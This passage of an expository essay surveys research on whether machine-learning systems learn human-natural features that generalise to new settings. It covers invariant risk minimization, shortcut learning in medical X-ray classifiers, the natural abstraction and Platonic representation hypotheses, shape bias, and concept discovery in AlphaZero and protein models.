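The training data do contain a warning about colour, because its link with the label is stronger in one training setting than in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed using such differences. Their *invariance criterion* accepts a feature only if its relation to the label is the same in every setting. If $\Phi(X)$ is what a network computes from the picture $X$, and $Y$ is the label, then

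$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h]$$

must not vary between settings, for any value $h$ that occurs in all of them. Shape passes, since a digit that looks "high" has the label "high" 75% of the time everywhere. Colour fails, with 80% in one training setting and 90% in the other. A feature that ignores the picture entirely also passes, so the method has to look for the most accurate predictor among those that meet the criterion.

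Their practical version, invariant risk minimization, adds a penalty to the ordinary training error. For each setting, the penalty measures how steeply the error would change if all the network's outputs were scaled up or down. A network that relies on colour should be 80% confident in one setting and 90% in the other. In log-odds, the scale such networks usually use for their outputs, these ideal values are $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. Any single output is too low for one setting or too high for the other, which increases the penalty. For shape, the ideal output is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ in both settings. With a heavy enough penalty, the network learns to use shape despite its lower accuracy. The resulting network was 70.8% accurate in the training settings and 66.9% accurate in the test setting.

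The method works only if developers keep the data from each setting separate. If they shuffle all the pictures together, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, and the combined data doesn't show that this link varies between settings. Splitting the shuffled pictures randomly into two halves doesn't help, because both halves have the same mixture. Arjovsky and colleagues add that dividing the data by an arbitrary variable can create false patterns and destroy the relation the developers are looking for. So a person still has to decide which differences to record, such as which hospital or camera a picture came from.

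The criterion does not favour features that people find natural. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a version of the task with the roles reversed, so that colour keeps its link with the label and the digit does not. The criterion then favours colour, although the practical method often failed to find it. The criterion does not help with Goodman's riddle either. "Green" and "grue" have applied to the same emeralds in every mine examined so far, so a learner cannot tell the two apart by comparing mines.

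### How invariance methods have fared

Many researchers have since proposed ways of finding features that hold across settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of these methods with ordinary training on seven collections of images, including coloured MNIST and some of Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures. They held out one setting at a time for testing and trained on the others, training 45,900 networks in all.

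Every method has adjustable settings of its own, such as the weight of the penalty, and the researchers tried three ways of choosing them.

| Basis for choosing a method's own settings | Coloured MNIST, ordinary training | Coloured MNIST, invariant risk minimization | All seven, ordinary training | All seven, invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pictures from the training settings | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
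| Accuracy on a training setting left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Accuracy in the test setting itself | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

(The figures for coloured MNIST average over all three choices of hidden setting, so they differ from those of Arjovsky and colleagues.)

Invariant risk minimization clearly helped on coloured MNIST only when the researchers tuned it on the test setting, which they did not regard as a fair test. In the example, a developer who picks the penalty by accuracy in the training settings will pick a weak one, because a weak penalty lets the network use colour, which raises that accuracy. Choosing the penalty this way therefore favours accuracy in the training settings, the preference the penalty was supposed to override. Across the seven collections, no method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point, however the researchers tuned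 it.

Later results have done little to change this. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still treats the strength of well-tuned ordinary training as the field's pivotal finding. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists 85.5% for ordinary training and 83.5% for invariant risk minimization on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, though it takes these figures from earlier papers. Small differences between methods can also reverse when the methods are rerun. CORAL, a method that makes the statistics of a network's internal features match across settings, had once beaten ordinary training on the camera-trap pictures by 47.6% to 46.1%. In the new runs in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), ordinary training won by 49.0% to 41.6%.

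*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the penalties do harm by raising the training error, and proposes minimising the penalty term only as far as possible without raising that error. This may suit ordinary photographs, but if applied strictly to coloured MNIST, it would keep the network relying on colour, because the network can't give up colour without raising the training error.

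The labels may better explain why ordinary training succeeds. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in all their collections except coloured MNIST, a change of setting alters the pictures but probably not which label is right for a given picture, so a sketch of a dog should still be labelled "dog". Arjovsky and colleagues discuss a possible reason, that people usually label photographs by looking at them. The features people see then help to cause the label, and will do so in any setting where people do the labelling. For such tasks, this is a more direct argument for human-natural features than Quine's appeal to evolution. It does not apply to an X-ray labelled by a biopsy result, because nobody's perception of the X-ray produced that label.

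When people know which feature is misleading, they can remove it. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that, in a related task with coloured digits, invariant risk minimization did no better than ordinary training, while a network given the digits in grey "worked perfectly". Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe randomly cropping and recolouring the training pictures as a way to remove features, and suspect that this contributed to their strong results for ordinary training.

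### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Medical images test a network harder than sketches of dogs do, because the machines, patients and record-keeping habits may all change at once. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

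The researchers trained networks on one or both of the larger collections and measured their AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
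| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections had a high AUC of 0.931 when tested on both together, but within either hospital it was hardly better than a network trained there alone. It could raise its AUC on the combined test by giving higher scores to everyone from Mount Sinai, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from there, while about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

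To use this shortcut, a network has to recognise the hospital from the picture. A network trained to do so correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token, visible to anyone, that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. But the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH pictures into 49 regions, on average about 36 regions were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence. Another network distinguished X-rays from Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department without a mistake. The researchers looked through the pictures only afterwards and learned that the departments used machines from different manufacturers.

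To test whether networks used the available shortcut, the researchers put together training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. In one group the rate was 5% at both hospitals, and the network's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. In another group the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH. The AUC then rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same mixture but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Since the researchers had changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals, this is strong evidence that networks rely on the hospital to the extent that it predicts pneumonia.

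The comparison with Indiana is less exact than it appears from these figures, because the Indiana collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The network trained on both full collections also did better on the Indiana data than either network trained on one. It may therefore have learned something useful about pneumonia from the more varied data, along with the shortcut.

### COVID-19 and the letters on an X-ray

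A shortcut was almost unavoidable in the data used to train the early COVID-19 detectors. Developers often took images of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of infected patients, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. Their second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, but still used separate archives for infected and uninfected patients.

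Each network did almost perfectly on new X-rays from its own collection and much worse on the other collection. According to DeGrave and colleagues, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 in one direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other. Taking both groups of patients from one region did not prevent this drop. The drop was as large for simpler networks and for networks tested only on infected patients in whose X-rays a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

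The researchers then looked for the features responsible. One method, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer, sometimes picked out the lungs but often picked out the letters that mark left and right, or the edges of the image. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The network's log-odds of infection for the uninfected patient rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one chance in a million to about one in two. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the network's estimate of the chance of infection.

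Other groups found similar failures. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, report high accuracy on sources that their networks had seen in training and poor accuracy on others. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found a drop within a single institution. Their model had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another, collected over a period that overlapped with the first but ended almost a year later. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that his group's results changed a lot with the data but little with the network's design.

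A test at a new hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient position differed similarly between infected and uninfected people in both of their X-ray collections. Networks could also identify a patient's sex, and whether the beam had passed through the body from the front or the back, at hospitals outside their training data. Any of these could raise a detector's score at a new hospital without giving it any information about the lungs.

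Zech and colleagues give a more worrying example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. The tube is easy to see, like the surgical ink around suspicious moles, and a network that relies on it might do well at many hospitals. But the network would miss untreated patients in an emergency department, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

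### Race, and fairness at new hospitals

Networks can also recognise a patient's race from X-rays using features that radiologists cannot identify. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, by Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022), reports AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 for recognising patients' self-reported race, and the networks could still do this with images from other hospitals. Among the ordinary explanations the researchers tested, body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55 and the patients' diseases with 0.61. Networks still recognised race in images filtered so heavily that a person could no longer tell they were X-rays.

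The signal these networks use to predict race may not come from the body. William Lotter found in 2024 that technical choices in taking and processing chest X-rays affect the networks' predictions of race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of age and sex from heart ultrasound videos worked at other institutions, while predictions of race were less accurate and carried over poorly. Hearts change with age and differ between men and women, but standard heart measurements hardly vary with race. The networks seemed to predict race indirectly, from other characteristics correlated with it in the training data. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

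This matters for diagnosis if a network uses race when looking for disease. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues studied this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained more than 3,000 networks to find diseases in chest X-rays, and others to find them in pictures of skin and eyes. They compared error rates between groups of patients, such as how often a network missed a disease in Black and in white patients. Networks whose internal features contained more information about race, age or sex tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups.

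Developers could close these gaps for patients from the same source as the training data, with little loss of accuracy. At new hospitals, however, the networks that had been fairest for the original patients were often no longer the fairest. The networks whose features contained the least information about the patient's group tended to lose the least fairness.

These results suggest that a feature can be projectible for one label but not for another. Suppose that some invisible pattern in X-rays reveals race equally well at every hospital. The pattern is then projectible for predicting race. But if a disease is common among one hospital's Black patients for local reasons, such as which neighbourhoods the hospital serves, the same pattern will be a poor guide to that disease elsewhere. A developer therefore has to test whether the feature's relation to the label that matters carries over to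 a new hospital.

### The retina as a contrary case

The network that told patients' sex from photographs of the retina is good evidence on the other side. It was less accurate in a test at a specialist eye hospital, but Korot and colleagues' more detailed results suggest that most of the loss came from damage to the part of the eye that carries the signal, rather than from a shortcut failing. Many of the 252 test photographs showed eyes with disease in the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The network was right for 69.4% of those eyes and 85.4% of the rest, compared with 86.5% on its original collection. So it lost hardly any accuracy on eyes with a healthy fovea, despite the new camera and new patients.

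People may be able to learn some of this signal. In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained a network to recognise sex from retinal photographs, and used the parts of the pictures it relied on to form 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes might differ. They tested these on new photographs, then retested the ones that held up on another new set, and five passed both tests. Men's eyes, for example, had longer blood vessels with more branches, and were darker around the optic nerve. The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had performed at chance before the training and did much better afterwards.

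The feature worked at a new hospital before anyone could describe it, which supports the predictive view. The naturalist view also has some support, because describing the feature gave researchers separate evidence that it belongs to the eye and not the camera. But the order of events favours the predictive view, since nobody would have looked for these differences if the network had been restricted to features that specialists already knew.

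### Does it help to make features more human?

The medical cases concern particular features. Some researchers have asked more generally whether networks perform better in new settings when their overall measure of similarity is closer to ours.

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths present a theory of few-shot learning, which means learning a new category from only a few labelled examples. The theory predicts that networks whose representations are either very similar to people's or very different from them will do this well, and that networks in between will do worst.

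A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose we ask which of two pictures is more similar to a third, and a network gives the human answer with probability $p$. If both answers are equally common, the network's answer carries $1 - H(p)$ bits of information about the human one, where

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is about 0.53 bits for $p = 0.9$ and zero for $p = 0.5$. It is about 0.53 bits again for $p = 0.1$, because anyone who knows that a network is nearly always wrong can reverse its answers. A few labels from a person can therefore be enough to correct a network that differs from people in a consistent way, but not one whose similarities are unrelated to ours.

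Sucholutsky and Griffiths found the predicted U-shape among 491 vision models. The models most similar to people also did better on photographs that tend to fool networks and on pictures from changed settings. They concluded that similarity to people is often sufficient for learning well from little data and coping with change, but not necessary. Because they compared existing models, another factor, such as better training data, could have made some models both more similar to people and more robust.

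In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues avoided part of this problem by changing the models.

1. They started with many human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out.
2. They adjusted a large vision model until it imitated these judgments.
3. They used this "teacher" to judge a much larger set of pictures that no person had compared.
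4. They trained other vision models further, so that their similarities matched the teacher's.

The researchers had noticed that ordinary models group things well at a fine level, such as breeds of dog, but often miss broader connections, such as those between different animals. After the extra training, the models agreed with people more closely at several levels, learned better from few examples, and made fewer mistakes under several kinds of shift.

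This is the best evidence so far that bringing a network closer to human judgments of similarity can itself make it more robust. But it doesn't support replacing the network's features with human ones. In an earlier study from 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that simply fitting a model to human judgments damaged the fine distinctions it had learned and made it worse at other tasks. The model improved when they changed the broad arrangement of categories and kept the fine distinctions. So the successful models combined human broad categories with fine distinctions the network had already learned.

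The tests also used mainly everyday pictures labeled by people, where a human sense of similarity has an advantage. In 2024 Shobhita Sundaram and colleagues trained models on a different set of human similarity judgments and tested them on a wider range of tasks. The models improved at several, such as counting objects and judging depth, but performed about the same as before on medical images. That fits Quine's evolutionary argument, which applies to everyday objects but not to X-rays.

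### Natural to people and still working

The documented cases in the table include features that are natural to people but not projectible, and projectible features that are not natural to people. We can't tell from them how often each combination occurs, because researchers write more about failures and surprises than about networks that recognise familiar things in familiar ways. This also makes it hard to find a real network that demonstrably relies on a single visible feature that lasts, so the table's example of one is artificial. For the hospital traces, the visible metal tokens may have contributed to the drop, although the networks could recognise the hospital without them.

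| | Still predicts in the new setting | Largely fails in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural to people** | The shape of a digit in coloured MNIST: accuracy of 73.5% in the training settings and 73.0% in the test setting (Arjovsky and colleagues) | Letters marking left and right on chest X-rays, one of the shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors whose AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 (DeGrave and colleagues) |
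| **Not natural to people** | Signs of a patient's sex in the retina: accuracy of 86.5% on the original collection and 85.4% at a new hospital for eyes with a healthy fovea (Korot and colleagues) | Traces of the hospital throughout a chest X-ray: AUC for pneumonia of 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana (Zech and colleagues) |

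## Whether learning systems come to share human features

If learning systems arrive at human features by themselves, developers do not have to choose between those features and other predictive ones. Two hypotheses imply that capable systems largely will. One came from the physics of how information spreads, and the other from measurements of neural networks.

### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but only the angle it has turned through affects the rest of the machine. Wentworth expects that, for most physical systems, a short summary similarly contains everything that matters far away. Under the hypothesis, everyday human concepts are such summaries, and many kinds of learner will settle on roughly the same ones. He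 presented this as an empirical claim that still needed testing.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one learner's concepts must be translatable into another's. They start from a problem they credit to Quine, that two models can make the same predictions and have quite different internal structures. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of a scene, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the link between the parts with hidden variables, or "latents". Alice's latent $\Lambda_A$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

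- *Mediation:* once $\Lambda_A$ is known, $X_1$ says nothing more about $X_2$.
- *Redundancy:* either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda_A$.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, and someone who knows it can't predict one portion any better by learning the details of the other.

If $\Lambda_A$ is natural and Bob's latent $\Lambda_B$ also satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. By redundancy, $\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda_B$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But these two quantities are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. So once $\Lambda_B$ is fixed, $\Lambda_A$ is fixed. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result is robust to small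 errors in the conditions, and that only natural latents have this guarantee.

The theorem supports human features less than its name suggests. For the left and right halves of a cow photograph, "cow" may pass the redundancy test, but it fails mediation, because even in a picture known to show a cow, a brown coat on the left makes a brown coat on the right more likely. A natural latent would have to include everything the two halves share, including the file's compression setting if that leaves a trace in both. The hospital traces in chest X-rays are similar, since many separate regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital. The theorem also does not apply to Goodman's riddle, because a learner who expects grue emeralds and one who expects green ones make different predictions.

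In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner set out the claims and proofs more systematically and criticised the project's progress and methods. Wentworth agreed that several key claims had lacked theoretical support. *Abstractions are not Natural* discusses what could count as evidence against the hypothesis. Two systems might have identical goals, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. If only the first develops a concept of blue, a defender can fairly reply that the second never had the necessary observations. But this reply limits the hypothesis to learners that observe the same things, unlike people and a classifier with an ultraviolet camera.

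### Counting shared neighbours

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claim that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same world behind them. The researchers suggest that networks converge because fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

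A network's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers it computes from it. Two networks' lists may differ in length, and the first number in one may not correspond to the first in the other, so researchers compare which inputs each network represents similarly. Huh and colleagues did this with Wikipedia pictures and their captions.

1. Give the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model.
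2. For each picture, find the $k$ other pictures that the vision network places nearest. Do the same for its caption in the language model.
3. Count how many of these neighbours belong to the same picture–caption pairs, divide by $k$, and average over the collection.

With $k = 10$, if a cow picture and its caption have two neighbours in common, they score 0.2.

The better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it shared with vision networks, although it had learned only from text. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on many tasks also resembled one another more than the weak ones did. The most direct evidence about human features is that language models arrange colour words roughly as people perceive the colours, with similar ones close together. Huh and colleagues recovered much the same arrangement by analysing which colours occur together in photographs.

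The highest score between vision and language models was 0.16 out of 1. On average, a picture and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance in a collection of 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement. They also exclude from their hypothesis systems built for a single narrow purpose, which may do better with shortcuts. A pneumonia detector is such a system, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect that it will avoid relying on the hospital traces.

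### What remains after closer measurement

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Some similarity scores rise when networks compute longer lists of numbers, even if the lists are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a close match by luck. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, recalculated the best match many times, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

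This correction removed most of the trend from measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs. For one of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for a measure of shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on how far apart they are.

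In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues object that this comparison changes two things at once, because the measures that kept their trend were both local and blind to distances. So they built a measure that ignores distances but covers the whole collection. For each network, it joins all the inputs with the set of links of smallest total length, then checks which links two networks share. Agreement on these links also increased with network size, but it weakened once the links had to have similar lengths. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the idealised mathematics behind the original hypothesis implies agreement on distances as well.

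The size of the collection matters even more. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, so two networks can agree because the collection has no closer match. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) added more pictures and captions in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The average share of ten nearest neighbours that a vision network and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. The vision network could now find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so adding candidates does not automatically lower the score this much.

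Agreement did stay stable when Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the collection and always compared the nearest 1%. But in a collection of 15 million, the nearest 1% is 150,000 items, so agreement shows little more than that both networks group vehicles together. They also tested 55 language models, many newer than those in the original work. Among the new models, those that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer matched vision networks more closely, although the trend partly continued on simpler language tests.

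Some of the similarity may come from the models' design rather than from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 between language models with random settings and 0.612 between trained ones. Models built to similar designs evidently start out alike, though the exact figures are uncertain because Gröger and colleagues found CKA unreliable across networks of different sizes.

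These comparisons are between networks, so even perfect agreement would not show whether the networks share features with people or have all learned the same compression trace. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) bases a related objection on what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to cows and also to empty pastures, it may represent cows and sometimes be mistaken, or it may correctly represent "cow or pasture". Measuring which inputs two networks group together cannot determine which of these interpretations is right.

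### Texture and shape

Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) compared people with image networks in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made pictures in which shape and texture matched different categories, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and asked people and networks to choose among 16 categories. *Shape bias* is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. It was about 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

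The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81% and was more robust to several kinds of image distortion. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the original training data, in which texture predicted the category well enough.

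| | Answers that follow shape |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 22% |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 81% |
| ViT-22B, a vision transformer trained on about 4 billion images | 87% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 99% |

In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported the figure for ViT-22B, and Priyank Jaini and colleagues the one for Imagen. Imagen learned to turn noise into pictures that fit a description, so Jaini's team had it classify a picture by finding which description best helped it remove noise from it. Models that answer questions about images are less consistent. In 2024, Paul Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% just by rewording the question.

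These results are the best evidence for convergence in vision, since nobody trained ViT-22B or Imagen to prefer shape. But a high shape bias does not mean that a network sees shape as people do. Tom Burgert and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the mixed pictures force a choice between two cues and do not measure how much a network depends on each. They instead removed shape, texture or colour from pictures and measured how much accuracy fell. Ordinary image networks depended mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and newer designs depended on it less. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite images more on texture. A preference for shape therefore seems to suit everyday photographs in particular.

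### More accurate, less like a primate

Huh and colleagues count the similarity between networks and brains as evidence for convergence. Neuroscientists measure this similarity by recording neurons while an animal looks at pictures, then checking how well a network's internal numbers predict the neurons' responses to new pictures. In the early 2010s, networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted responses in the inferotemporal cortex, an area primates use to recognise objects.

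Drew Linsley and colleagues (2023) found that this had reversed. Their paper, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, reports three experiments with recordings from monkeys. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they became worse at predicting the neurons' activity. Maps of which parts of a picture excited the neurons showed that the networks relied on different parts, and the more accurate networks differed more. The trade-off disappeared when the researchers also trained networks to rely on the parts that people consider important, so a network can be accurate without being unlike a primate.

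Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and reported in 2024 that as the networks grew, their match with neurons levelled off, while their match with people's choices kept improving. In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks with people at picking the odd one out of three objects. A network's size and design had hardly any effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and task had a much larger one. This makes it less likely that increasing a network's size will by itself lead it to judge similarity as people do.

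### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed that many human chess concepts, such as king safety, could be read from its internal numbers. This is better evidence of convergence than the language models provide, because AlphaZero had no human games to imitate. But AlphaZero plays far better than any person, which suggests that it has also learned concepts that people lack.

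In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and humans don't. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's internal numbers and kept only concepts that passed two tests.

1. Find positions where AlphaZero chose one line of play over a plausible alternative. Look for a direction that separates the positions in the chosen line from those in the rejected one, using as few of the internal numbers as possible.
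2. Keep a direction only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstruct it better than patterns from human games do. This is the test of novelty.
3. Train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for the concept. Keep the concept only if this version then chooses better moves in other positions that involve it.

Four of the world's strongest grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied puzzles along with AlphaZero's answers, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first ones, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

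The gains are encouraging but uncertain. Each player attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the smallest gain was a single extra puzzle. The study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The test with the weaker program is better evidence that the concepts could be taught, though that program was another version of the same network. Even so, the experiment suggests that grandmasters can learn concepts missing from centuries of chess writing, and so that the list of human features is not fixed.

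### Unlabelled features in a protein model

Elana Simon and James Zou searched more broadly in *InterPLM* (2025). They studied ESM-2, a network that learns by filling in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Because a network may pack many features into the same numbers, they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite ESM-2's internal numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. They then compared each entry with biologists' annotations of the proteins.

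In a single layer, up to 2,548 entries closely matched known biological concepts, such as sites where a protein binds another molecule, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. When the researchers examined ESM-2's original units one at a time, they found at most 46 clear matches. Someone who examined only single units would therefore have greatly underestimated how much the network's features overlap with known biological concepts.

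Other entries were active on consistent groups of proteins but matched no annotation. Some of these may be real biological patterns that nobody has named, and others may be artifacts of ESM-2 or the autoencoder. At least one entry picked out a known motif in a protein whose record did not list it, and a separate database confirmed that the motif was there. This check was possible because biologists already knew of the motif, whereas confirming an unknown pattern would take a laboratory experiment.

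### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so describing a machine's concept in existing words will often distort it. They propose naming such concepts with new words that are general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to convey something precise.

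Researchers added a made-up word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that stands for the word, using examples of the behaviour they wanted. One such word let users control the length of answers, and another made the answers more varied. In both cases, people were teaching the model a human concept. The demonstrations did not attempt the reverse, in which people learn a word for something only the machine distinguishes, although this would help more with inscrutable features.

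In a follow-up paper later that year, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain their new words in ordinary English, then tested the explanations by using them in place of the words. Some explanations contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated to the new word but that affect the model in a similar way. A model can therefore use an English word competently and still associate it with something that no English speaker would.

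### Sharing a concept, standing in for it, and giving the same answer

Two systems can give the same answers while using different features, as the rules for cows and camels did on most of the test photographs, so matching answers are weak evidence of shared concepts. Millière and Buckner (2026) make the same point in *The Philosophy of Language Models* using cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence, since a model that does well on a test may only be relying on a shortcut.

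In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2023), the philosopher Florian Boge argues that networks sometimes develop internal structures that give them abilities people get from concepts. He calls these structures "functional concept proxies". A network with a proxy for "cow" might respond to cows on beaches as well as in pastures, and use that response in several tasks. Boge's account doesn't require that the network understand what a cow is.

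Being able to read a concept off a network's internal numbers shows only that the information is present, as Millière and Buckner explain. The network may not use it, so researchers need more evidence to show that the network has a proxy. Changing the numbers provides better evidence. When researchers erased information about whether a noun was singular or plural from a language model, the model became worse at choosing the matching verb, so it had been using that information. Many of the matches in AlphaZero and ESM-2 show only that the information is present, although Simon and Zou also steered some of ESM-2's predictions by adjusting individual features.

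For a system to share a human concept, its proxy would also have to pick out roughly the same things as the concept in unfamiliar cases and support roughly the same further conclusions. Measurements by Koepke and colleagues suggest how this can fail. Vision networks and language models both separate cars from cows, but they differ in which cars they represent as most alike.

Boge worries mainly about proxies for features that people have no concept of. Researchers often compare networks that use shortcuts to Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' movements. An "actually smart Hans" would be a network that succeeds by tracking something real that scientists cannot identify. Scientific predictions would then improve without human understanding keeping up.

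Timo Freiesleben, in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, questions the common belief that networks must develop human concepts to perform complex tasks. He concludes that they may learn human concepts, non-human ones or both, and that the evidence is against finding human concepts in single units. Good prediction constrains a network's outputs, but many internal arrangements can produce the same outputs. This fits Boge's position, since a proxy can work without matching any human concept. The two differ mainly in emphasis. Boge asks what proxies contribute to science, while Freiesleben asks what we can infer about a network's internals from its success.

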